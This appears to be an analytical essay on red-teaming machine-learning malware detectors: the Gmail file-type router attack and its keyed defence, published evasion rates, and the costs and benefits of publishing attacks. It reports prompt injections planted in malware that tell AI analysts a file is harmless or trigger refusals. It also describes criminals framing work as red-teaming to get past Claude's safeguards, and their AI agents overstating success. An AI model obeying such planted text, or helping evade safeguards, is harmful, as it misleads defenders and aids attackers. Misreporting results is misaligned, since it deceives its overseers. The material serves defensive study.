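| Signatures | Block files that match known malware, and clear files on a list of known harmless ones | Hundredths of a second |
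| Static model | Scores the file without running it | Fractions of a second |
| Behaviour model | Runs the file in a sandbox and scores the record of what it did | Often several seconds |

Human analysts examine some of the files afterwards, looking for new threats and for harmless programs that the models misclassify. Vendors may run part of the analysis on their own servers, and an EDR product keeps monitoring a program after it starts. An email service may also have a router, which identifies each attachment's type and sends the attachment to a scanner for that type.

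Many products use the static model's score to decide which files to run in a sandbox, because running every file would take too long. Suppose a product clears any file that scores below 0.2, blocks any file above 0.9, and runs the rest in the sandbox. If an attacker lowers a malicious file's score from 0.95 to 0.6, the static model no longer blocks it, but the sandbox still runs it and may catch it. If the attacker lowers the score to 0.1, the product clears the file without running it. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can aim for a score below the lower threshold, and they accept this risk in exchange for saving computing time.

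The sandbox can miss malware because it stops each program after a fixed time, and because some malware stays inactive when it detects that it is in a sandbox. Components can also crash on unusual files, but the product must still return a verdict. If it defaults to "harmless", the file gets through.

Ponte and colleagues built a three-layer system called OBELISK so that they could attack it as a whole. Attackers who knew more about the system evaded it more often, and their attacks also made it slower to respond. Training the later layers only on files that earlier layers hadn't settled saved a good deal of computing with little loss of ordinary detection, but it made the system easier to evade. But the attacks covered only the signatures and the static model, because the researchers found no effective way of altering malware to fool the behaviour model, which is the last layer.

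### How much of an improvement gets through

When every layer examines every file, the product misses only what all the layers miss:

malware missed by the product = malware missed by the model × share of it that every other layer also misses

Suppose testers alter 1,000 malicious files. The model misses 200 of them, the other layers catch 180 of those, and 20 get through. Hardening then cuts the model's misses to 50, lowering its evasion rate from 20% to 5%. The number of files that get past the whole product could fall from 20 to zero or not change at all, depending on whether the other layers were already catching the files the model now detects.

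| Which files does the hardened model still miss? | Missed by the model | Missed by the product |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 20 that got through before | 50 | 0 |
| A typical mixture | 50 | 5 |
| All of the 20 that got through before | 50 | 20 |

In the last row, another layer was already catching every extra file that the model catches. This could happen if the same malware is hard for every layer, for instance because it is unlike anything the vendor has seen. An improvement is worth more when it covers malware that the other layers can't recognise, and testers can find out whether it does only by running those layers.

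A weak component can also undo most of the benefit of a strong one. Suppose an email service's PDF scanner catches 99% of the malicious PDFs it receives, but attackers can get the router to send 90% of their PDFs to a different scanner that catches none of them. The service then catches only about 10% overall, and improving the PDF scanner from 99% to 99.9% would make almost no difference.

### The file-type model in Gmail

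In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported a weakness of this kind in Gmail. Gmail first checks attachments for signatures of known malware. It then identifies each file's type, partly with the Magika model, and sends the file to one or more specialised scanners. It isn't practical for Google to run its most advanced scanners on every attachment, so Gmail relies on this routing step to choose the right scanners.

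The Gmail team added Magika alongside older file-type checks because it was more accurate on many important types. By Google's own figures, it identified file types 12% better than the earlier rules, as measured by F1, and 11% more files reached scanners designed for malicious documents. Magika's developers had openly warned that they hadn't designed it to withstand attacks, and they invited outsiders to look for files that fooled it. Adding it improved ordinary detection but gave attackers a new target that was much easier than a specialised scanner. An attacker now only had to keep a malicious PDF from reaching the PDF scanner, instead of making it look harmless to that scanner.

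The researchers, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, got the Gmail team's permission before testing the live service. They sent malware only to accounts they controlled and did not publish the attack code. A few test files suggested that Gmail used the published version of Magika, so the researchers could study the model privately and save the live service for a final check.

The main test covered seven common file formats and allowed only changes that left a file in working order. With 13 bytes changed, Magika got the file type wrong 90% of the time, and with no limit on the number of bytes, it got the type wrong every time. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, so 13 bytes is nearly 1% of its input, though a much smaller share of a file that may run to several megabytes.

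The 90% is a rate of misrouting. Gmail didn't necessarily deliver 90% of the altered malware, because a misrouted file still had to get past the signatures, the other file-type checks and whichever scanner received it. Nasr and colleagues report only one demonstration against the whole service, in which one malicious PDF reached another of their own accounts.

Two choices by the researchers made that delivery easier. They used a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, so that signatures wouldn't stop it, and they removed its file extension, because Gmail sends anything labelled as a PDF to the PDF scanner however Magika classifies it. The missing extension makes the file less useful to a criminal. The file opened normally on the version of Linux that the researchers tried, but on other systems an attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension. The account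 of the demonstration doesn't report what Gmail did with the same PDF before the researchers modified it, so the demonstration doesn't meet the usual standard for an evasion.

So the demonstration shows that the attack can work, but doesn't measure how often it would. That was enough to justify a repair, because it confirmed that fooling a component that doesn't look for malware could help malware get through the whole service. A red team that tested only Gmail's malware scanners would have missed this weakness.

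### Six ways to protect the router

The researchers then worked with Gmail's engineers on a defence. They assumed that Google would keep the model used in Gmail secret but leave a version of Magika public, and that attackers would train surrogate models using the public design and similar data. The table compares the six defences they tried.

| Defence | How attackers could respond | Accuracy on ordinary files |
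|---|---|---|
| Retrain the same design from a new random start | Train several surrogates, which brings success close to that of a direct attack | Little change |
| Use a different design for the private model | Train surrogates with a variety of designs | Little change |
| Keep secret which bytes the model reads | Train many surrogates that read different bytes, for over 90% success | Little change |
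| Adversarial training | Change more bytes than the training allowed for, for nearly 100% success | Falls from 99% to 97%, then below 90% |
| Train the public model to respond differently from the private one | Train more surrogates in the same way | Little change |
| Scramble the input with a secret key | Change 50 bytes, for about 20% success | Small loss at the setting chosen |

Adversarial training, the standard repair for a malware detector, worked poorly here. Protecting Magika against changes of up to ten bytes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and protecting it against changes of up to fifteen bytes lowered it below 90%. Attackers could still get round the defence by changing a few more bytes.

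Most of the other defences failed because attackers could imitate them. Google could keep secret which parts of a file the model read, but there were only so many sensible choices, and attackers could train surrogates to cover them. The researchers tried as many as 4,096. They also found that the attack took less work if attackers sent probe files and used the results to narrow down the choices.

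The defence that worked relies on a key instead. Before the model reads a file, a small part of AES, a standard cipher, scrambles the bytes in blocks of 16. Google trains the model on scrambled input, so the model learns the patterns its own key produces. An attacker can copy the method but not the key, and there are far too many possible keys to train a surrogate for each. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the researchers used only one because the full cipher would also hide the patterns the model needs. More rounds lowered accuracy considerably. One round added less than a millionth of a second per file.

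To test the defence, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker 512 surrogates, each trained with a different key. The attacker succeeded about 20% of the time by changing 50 bytes, whereas before the repair, changing 13 bytes worked 90% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the new defence, since only the earlier attacker had the real model. But a privately retrained model without the key gave little protection against several surrogates, so most of the improvement probably came from the key.

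Google put the defence into Gmail, and the researchers report that none of their attacks still works on the service. They acknowledge that the defence would fail if the key and the model leaked, because an attacker could then target the real model again. An attacker who tests variants on the live service instead of using surrogates can also do better than 20%, and changing many bytes sometimes fools the model even when the changes are random. The aim was to make the router hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the service. That is a sensible goal for one component among several, but reaching it depends on how strong the others are, which the study didn't measure.

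### Signatures in front of a learned model

Gmail was weaker than its malware scanners because of a component outside them, but other components can make a product stronger than its model. In *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when signatures check Windows files before a learned model does. They combined about 2,700 published detection rules with two kinds of model that read EMBER's features, a set of decision trees and a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between malicious and harmless files.

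The rules alone caught 23% of the malware in the main test set and 34% of the malware collected three months after the training data. That makes them a weak detector, but they helped a good deal against an attack that adds content from harmless programs to malware. Adding more content generally helped more malware evade the models alone, but it eventually made the malware easier for the combined systems to catch.

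Ponte and colleagues give two reasons. The attack could add content but couldn't remove the patterns that the rules match, so an altered file set off the same rules as the original. Some of the added content also set off a rule by itself. It came from a harmless program that the rule's author had exempted, but the exemption didn't apply when the attack copied only parts of the program. Defenders can rely on the first effect as long as attackers only add content. The second was luck, and an attacker who copied from other harmless programs would avoid it.

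The researchers trained the models in the combined systems only on files that the rules hadn't settled, and they present this as a way to make detectors more robust and need fewer resources. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of training on less data, because the combined systems differed from the ordinary models in both. Both reasons the researchers give for the improvement concern the rules, so the reduced training may have contributed nothing. It may even have done harm, since the same group found in 2026 that training on less data made OBELISK easier to evade.

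The rules also set a minimum number of false alarms, because even a perfect model behind them couldn't remove the ones they raise. They flagged 0.96% of the harmless files in the main test set and 0.89% in the later one, both roughly nine times the 0.1% limit. The owner can't lower these rates by adjusting a threshold, because a rule either matches or doesn't. Some of the alarms may be defensible, since the flagged files included unwanted software of the kind that some antivirus products block on purpose, but others were legitimate installers. The owner can delete the rules that cause the most false alarms, but would also lose their malware detections.

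### Evasion rates for research models and products

Published evasion rates are often close to 100% for research models, but range from a few per cent to nearly 100% for commercial products.

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček report that of the 18,750 family-sorted malware files that EMBER originally caught, 98.35% evaded it after alteration. Those files made up 42.1% of the collection. Across the whole collection, EMBER missed 57.9% of the originals and 92.5% of the altered versions. The researchers kept whichever variant of each file did best against EMBER, within size limits and without checking that it still worked, so the 98.35% is close to a best case for the attacker. The newer EMBER2024 classifier caught 97.6% of the same originals, and attacks aimed at it succeeded much less often.

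The variants did less well against commercial products on VirusTotal. Some of the roughly 70 engines missed many variants, but most of the ten leading products that Košťál and Jureček singled out still performed well. Attack programs aimed at EMBER were particularly ineffective against these products.

Kozák and Jureček (2023), in *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate*, attacked leading antivirus products directly, with 2,000 malware samples. Their most successful single attack program evaded detection 2.14% to 34.48% of the time, depending on the product. When they ran a second program after the first, the evasion rate rose to 44.8% against the weakest product and averaged 15.9% across all of them. This average is of little use to a customer, who normally has only one of the products.

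Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed MalGuise, the attack that Li and colleagues used against their Windows detector. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, they report success rates above 95% in most tests against three research models. They then tested MalGuise on five antivirus products, using 1,000 malicious files. The basic version's success rate ranged from 11.29% against Kaspersky to 70.63% against Microsoft's product. A version tuned on one of the research models did slightly better against all five, reaching at most 74.97%.

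In 2025, Outflank, a company that makes tools for red teams, trained a language model to write programs that evade Microsoft's EDR product, Defender for Endpoint. About 8% of the attempts succeeded.

| Attack | Target | Evasion rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Košťál and Jureček | EMBER | 98.35% | Files that EMBER had caught, using the best of several variants |
| Ling and colleagues | Three research models | Mostly above 95% | Files that the model had caught |
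| Ling and colleagues | Five antivirus products | 11.29–74.97% | A sample of 1,000 files, with two versions of the attack |
| Kozák and Jureček | Leading antivirus products | 15.9% on average | A sample of 2,000 files, using the best pair of attack programs |
| Outflank | Microsoft Defender for Endpoint | About 8% | Attempts by a language model |

### Why the rates can't be ranked

The table does not show that products are about six times as hard to evade as research models, or that products improved steadily from 2023 to 2025, although the third column could be read that way.

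Ling and colleagues tested Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint under its earlier name, Defender ATP. Their tool, MalGuise, evaded it about 70% of the time, while Outflank's model evaded it about 8% of the time. The product may have improved between the tests, but the tests also differed in almost every other way. MalGuise alters existing malware to mislead static analysis. Its developers note that the alterations don't change the program's behaviour, so they don't help against a model that analyses behaviour. A file that passes the scan may therefore still set off an alarm when it runs. EDR products are designed to raise such alarms, so a test of the whole product should produce a lower evasion rate than a test of its file scanner.

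The rates also measure different things. Outflank's 8% is a share of attempts, so an attacker who could keep trying would succeed about once in every twelve tries. The 98.35% is a share of files, after several attempts at each. If Outflank had reported the share of tasks in which at least one of twenty attempts worked, its figure would have been much higher for the same product and attack.

Some of the variants may not have been working malware. Ling and colleagues took a tenth of the variants that evaded the research models, compared their recorded behaviour with that of the originals, and found that more than 91% matched. If the same share held for the variants that evaded Microsoft's product, the 74.97% would fall to about 68%. The 98.35% can't be corrected in this way. Kozák and Jureček themselves warn that many developers of attack programs check only in theory that the malware still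 works, and that this isn't enough.

Vendors may set up their engines differently on VirusTotal than on customers' computers, for example without analysis on the vendor's servers. Ling and colleagues avoided VirusTotal for their product tests because the service advises against using its engines to compare products.

Comparisons within a single study are safer. MalGuise did much worse against most of the products than against the research models, although the researchers, malware collection and attack were the same. Košťál and Jureček cite a similar result for AMG, one of their attack programs. Its learned strategy evaded EMBER 53.84% of the time, but evaded commercial products on VirusTotal only 2.31% of the time on average. Products are evidently harder to evade when the attacker has prepared on a research model, but they can be easy to evade when the attacker prepares for them directly.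 According to its developers, another attack program, MalwareTotal, got past two commercial products 92.63% and 98.52% of the time.

AMG also did better against products when it chose its changes at random (11.65% success) than when it used the strategy it had learned on EMBER (2.31%). The learned strategy had evidently adapted to weaknesses in EMBER that the products didn't share. So the attack that works best in a red team's test of the model may not be the one that most threatens the product. If the owner hardens the model against the first attack and criminals use the second, the model's test results will improve much more than the product's.

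### Does a better model make a better product?

Hardening can greatly reduce evasion of a model tested alone. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) alternated attack and retraining over several rounds on detectors for three malware families. Evasion rates, which had been as high as 90% after simpler retraining, fell to between 0% and 1.89%. But each detector was a single random forest with no signatures before it and no behaviour monitoring after it, so we can't tell from this result how many more infections hardening would prevent in a whole product.

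Direct evidence about products is scarce and mostly comes from vendors. Microsoft's figure of 200,000 devices a month is the most relevant, because it counts malware that one model blocked and nothing else did, which means the model improved the product as a whole. CrowdStrike's figures instead describe its model's scores and an experimental detection rate. The Gmail study shows that a repair tested in research can be deployed in a service with a vast number of users, but it doesn't report how much more malware the service now stops.

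Premise 6 is therefore plausible but poorly tested. It is most likely to hold where the model makes the final decision, as it does for files that a product clears without running them, or where the model recognises malware that the other layers can't. It is least likely to hold where another layer already catches the same files, or where attackers can keep a file from reaching the model. An owner who doesn't know which case applies could easily spend months hardening the strongest part of the product.

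The red team needs to attack the product both as a whole and in parts. When an attack fails with every layer switched on, that is a good result, but the team can't tell from it whether the model, a signature or an analyst stopped the attack. The product should therefore record which layer stopped each variant. After hardening the model, the owner can send the same altered malware through the product twice, once with the old model and once with the new one, and count how many files go on to do harm each time. For Gmail, that would mean comparing how many altered attachments arrive with the old router and with the new one.

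## Whether tests resemble real attacks, and whether they help real attackers

Even a test of the whole product can mislead its owner if criminals attack differently. Many research attacks compute gradients, which show how much each input number raises or lowers a model's score. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that criminals seldom need to. If they are right, many testers are imitating a rare kind of attacker, which would undermine premise 2 of the argument for red-teaming. Publishing attacks that criminals wouldn't have thought of may also help them, contrary to premise 7.

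### Why criminals may not bother with gradients

The paper grew out of a 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning, where people from industry told researchers that "real attackers guess". Two of its six authors, Hyrum Anderson and Fabio Pierazzi, had worked on attacks against malware detectors. It argues on economic grounds that defenders should prepare first for cheap attacks, because a criminal wants money or data and will choose the cheapest method that works.

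Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by such an attack. They also got data from a security company that uses a deep-learning model to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the model gave inconclusive results for 9,000 samples, which experts had to sort by hand. Most of these were unlike anything in the model's training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

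This evidence could miss successful attacks. The 9,000 samples all scored close to the threshold, so a page that an attacker had pushed far below it would have passed as harmless and never reached the experts. The incident database includes only attacks that somebody recognised and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients even though nobody can prove it, and they call for forensic methods that could detect this.

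The second case is Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers stop attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts, and deep learning is mostly useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response is delayed and combines several layers, so a spammer may not know that a model was involved and can't easily learn from the system by trial and error. Antivirus software that a criminal can install at home offers much less of this protection.

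The third case comes from the phishing track of the 2021 evasion contest, which rewarded teams for using few queries. The winners needed only 320 but were the last to submit a solution, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Using fewer queries can therefore take much longer, and a criminal may care more about time. Researchers rarely measure time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human effort.

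Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, and finds that many took place in academia or without malicious intent. The Cylance bypass would also fall into this group, since researchers carried it out. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises the same objection for systems that detect network intrusions, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no real attacker is known to have used gradients, so it adds little evidence.

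The objection that tests don't resemble real attacks is strong for tests that change every pixel in an image of a file. It is weaker for tests in which the tester submits variants and sees only the verdicts, because malware developers already do this with VirusTotal. Guessing can work well, as random choice did in the REPLICANT experiments, so a detector's owner has reason to test against attackers who guess.

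### When the model is the easiest part to beat

Nasr and colleagues accept that attacking a model is rarely the easiest way to reach a criminal's goal, but they present Gmail as an exception. Disguising malware well enough to get past a specialised scanner is usually laborious, whereas the researchers fooled the router in front of the scanners by changing a few bytes. They found those changes by adapting a published attack on language models. They add that different people could write the malware and fool the model, since the two jobs take different skills.

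This shows that the easiest way to attack a particular product can be to attack its model. The attackers were researchers, though, so criminals may not have noticed this.

A broader reply is that automation changes the price. For a criminal who builds an attack tool:

cost per attack = cost of building the tool / number of attacks + cost of each run

Suppose a tool takes $20,000 of skilled work to build, costs almost nothing to run and is used in 100 attacks. It adds $200 to the cost of each attack, so a criminal who can buy a disguise service for $100 an attack will do that instead. If AI coding agents reduce the work to $5,000, the tool adds only $50 an attack and becomes the cheaper choice.

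The 2023 objection itself suggests that this could happen. The researchers' poster quotes a remark that optimisation is the cheap part of such an attack, and that the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious marks. Coding agents make engineering cheaper. The economic argument still holds, but its conclusion depends on prices that have been changing since 2023.

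### A criminal group's test laboratory

Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, published in June 2026, describes a laboratory where criminals tested their tools against EDR products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Sophos discovered it because one of the laboratory's machines, registered in a customer's account, set off alerts.

The group ran one simulated computer with Sophos's product, one with CrowdStrike's and, as a control, one with no EDR. A tool that fails on the control is broken, while a tool that fails only on the protected machines has probably been blocked. Research teams need the same check to tell a detected variant from a broken one.

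According to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), the group used about a dozen AI agents. One of them, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for the others, which tested tools, wrote documentation and set up machines. People reviewed the results between rounds. The project produced nearly 80 modules for testing more than 70 techniques. Sophos judges that the agents cut weeks of work to days. Sophos found no AI in the malware itself.

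The agents had instructions to read articles by SpecterOps, which provides red-teaming, extract techniques from them and try these in the laboratory. The group also seems to have taken ideas from the research blogs of Kaspersky, Palo Alto Networks and Bishop Fox. It called its project a red-team framework, which Sophos thinks was probably meant to get around Claude's safeguards against developing malware.

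The agents reported many failures at first and almost universal success after several revisions, but Sophos says the recorded test output doesn't necessarily support this claim. In Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026), Sophos's Rafe Pilling says hallucination, language models' tendency to make things up, probably explains part of the discrepancy. Sophos has linked the operator to ransomware and data theft, but it doesn't say how many victims' EDR products failed because of the laboratory's work.

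Nobody knows how common such laboratories are. Sophos calls this case unusual because the group left its framework on a device that analysts could examine, and suspects that AI-assisted attacks are more common than vendors can prove. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, drew on more than 400 of its samples for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). But the collection includes malware that only imitates an AI brand, so its size doesn't show how often criminals use AI to evade detection.

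### Malware that addresses the AI analyst

Some criminals do attack AI models, but they use written text rather than gradient-based methods. Analysts increasingly give the text inside a suspicious file to a language model and ask what the file does. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes four malware families that contain text meant to influence the model's answer. Cisco Talos, the security research group that published the findings, collected 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026. In the earliest family, the attackers added a two-line comment telling AI tools that the script is harmless. The comment has no effect when the malware runs.

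The best of these techniques swayed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of Talos's test runs. The text has to be readable to work, so defenders can always search for it. Fetterman advises defenders to build tools whose models treat text in a sample as evidence and never as an instruction.

Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes a variation on this idea, in which spyware begins with text about nuclear and biological weapons, apparently to make an AI model refuse to read further.

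The 35% isn't an evasion rate, because the language model is only one part of an analysis, and malware that misleads it may still set off an ordinary detector. The cases do show that criminals will attack an AI component when the attack takes only a few lines of text, as Apruzzese and colleagues would predict.

### How realistic the tests are

Only some kinds of test resemble real attacks. White-box tests usually give the tester more knowledge of the detector than criminals seem to have, so they are better for guiding repairs than for estimating how often criminals succeed.

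Tests that submit variants to a complete product and observe only whether it reacts are much closer to how the group worked in the laboratory that Sophos found. The group changed its tools, ran them and tried again, and nothing in Sophos's account suggests that it calculated gradients or trained a surrogate model. It also kept looking for new techniques in whatever it read, whereas most research tests use a fixed list of changes. A red team could imitate this by adding recently published techniques before each test.

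Realism also affects which defences are worth having. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence can be valuable even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Gmail's secret key is a defence of this kind.

### Hutchins's case for basic defences

An owner might do better to spend the money elsewhere. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, disputes the claim that only AI can stop attackers who use AI. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he points out that attacks were automated long before generative AI. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds. Language models also run far more slowly than ordinary code.

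He argues that most criminals haven't adopted generative AI because they can buy better tools from other criminals. He also thinks that publicity makes AI attacks look more common than they are. Vendors and news sites spent weeks discussing PromptLock, the supposed first AI-powered ransomware, before it turned out to be a university project that nobody had used in a real attack.

Hutchins prefers proven defences that need no AI, such as protecting stored passwords, dividing a network so that an intruder can't move freely, and automatically isolating infected machines. These measures limit the damage from malware that a detector misses, whether or not a red team anticipated how it would get through.

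flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a reply on a security blog, agrees about the defences but not about the evidence. Hutchins bases much of his case on years of seeing inside criminal operations, which readers can't check. The reply also brings up a case that he leaves out, in which an amateur used commercial AI tools to break into at least fourteen companies. The published logs show that he presented his requests as authorised red-teaming, as the group in the Sophos case did.

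Accepting Hutchins's priorities doesn't mean giving up on detectors. After its discovery, Sophos also recommends basics such as prompt software updates and two-factor authentication, but its list includes EDR. A company without these basics should probably fix that before it pays for another round of hardening. Detector vendors face a different choice, since they can't divide their customers' networks for them.

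### What defenders gain from publication

Publishing an attack is useful mainly because somebody may then repair the weakness. Google released the code for the defence it had deployed in Gmail, so other companies with similar models can use it. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that publishing Magika made their attack easier, but argue that it also let researchers study and improve a realistic system.

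Publishing attacks also lets researchers test detectors against the same ones. McFadden and colleagues could not have shown that four other attacks had made the DRMD detector look safe without rerunning those attacks under equal conditions. Apruzzese and colleagues found that just half of the 88 papers in their review had released their code. They want more authors to do so, because peer reviewers don't always spot mistakes in experiments. They released their own contest data and screenshots of 100 evasive phishing pages.

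Publication also puts pressure on vendors. Cylance issued a patch three days after Skylight published its bypass. Ling and colleagues suggest that independent testing organisations could use MalGuise to compare antivirus products, which would give customers better evidence than a vendor's own figures.

But publishing an attack can give criminals a complete method without giving defenders enough to stop it. When Ling and colleagues retrained their three research models on MalGuise's variants, the attack still succeeded 51%, 55% and 83% of the time, down from more than 95% in most of the earlier tests. They also wrote two detection rules using everything they knew about how MalGuise worked. Together the rules caught about 68% of the altered malware but flagged 2.95% of harmless files, nearly thirty times the 0.1% that many owners can accept. Li and colleagues had more success when they hardened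 a different detector, though MalGuise had been weak against that one even before the hardening.

### What criminals gain

The laboratory that Sophos found is direct evidence that criminals read security research. Simple tricks can also spread quickly. Talos found that in the 15 months after the first script with the comment for AI tools reached VirusTotal, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts, from at least four separate actors. They may have copied it from malware rather than a research paper, but a published trick that needs no skill would be just as easy to copy.

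Criminals can exploit published software flaws quickly. Sophos reports that attackers exploited one flaw within 24 hours of a demonstration being published, and another within 36 hours of its disclosure. Customers can install a patch for such a flaw, but a weakness in a detector may have no complete fix, so an attack on it could remain useful for much longer.

Withholding code may also become less useful if AI agents can rebuild an attack from a written description. The criminals in the Sophos case tried this, but their records don't reliably show how often it worked.

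### Ways to limit the risk

Skylight gave Cylance no advance notice, which left customers with a publicly known weakness until the patch came. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, published only after the repair and with the Gmail team's approval, and only universities can request the attack code. Because they adapted public methods, a capable criminal could reproduce the work, but would have to do the engineering.

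Ling and colleagues share the code for their attack, MalGuise, only with verified academic researchers, as several earlier teams did with theirs. This keeps the code from casual criminals, but it also excludes vendors and testing organisations, which Ling and colleagues name as likely users. A vendor that wanted to fix its product would have to rebuild MalGuise from the paper, just as a criminal would. It would make more sense to vet people by what they need the code for than by whether they work at a university.

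Advance notice works well when a weakness affects one company's product and that company can fix it, as Google could, but less well when many products share the weakness. The strategy REPLICANT learned, for example, also worked against detectors quite unlike the one it had trained on. Warning one vendor about such a strategy would leave the others exposed, and waiting until every vendor had a fix might mean never publishing.

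### What would show which side gains more

Suppose a vendor needs 30 days to fix a weakness after a researcher reports it, and criminals need 10 days to start using a published attack. If the researcher stays silent and criminals find the weakness themselves, the vendor takes 50 days to notice and fix it. The table shows how many days criminals would have a working attack.

| What the researcher does | Criminals would have found the weakness anyway | Criminals would not have found it |
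|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 50 days | 0 days |
| Publishes at once | 20 days | 20 days |
| Warns the vendor and publishes after the repair | 0 days | 0 days |

Publishing at once is better than silence only if criminals would have found the weakness anyway. Publishing after the repair does best in both columns, but the zeros assume that criminals don't find the weakness during the first 30 days and that the repair is complete. If the repair stops only half of the attacks, as some of the repairs against MalGuise did, criminals can keep using the published method indefinitely.

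To find out whether publishing an attack technique helps attackers or defenders more, researchers would need to know how often it appeared in malware before and after publication, compared with similar techniques that nobody published. They would also need to know how many infections the resulting fixes prevented. Vendors hold most of this information, and someone would first have to develop a reliable way to recognise a particular technique in a malicious file.

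The Sophos case can't settle the question because it involves only one group, whose claims of success are doubtful, and nobody knows what the group would have tried without the blogs. The blogs may also have helped EDR vendors block those techniques. That could be why the agents failed so often at first, though Sophos doesn't say so.

Premise 7 is strongest for private testing, where the owner repairs the detector and criminals learn nothing unless the variants or tools leak. It is also plausible for research published after an effective repair, as in Gmail's case. It remains unproven for published attacks that defenders can only partly stop, and researchers have good reason to share the code for those attacks only with people who can use it for defence.
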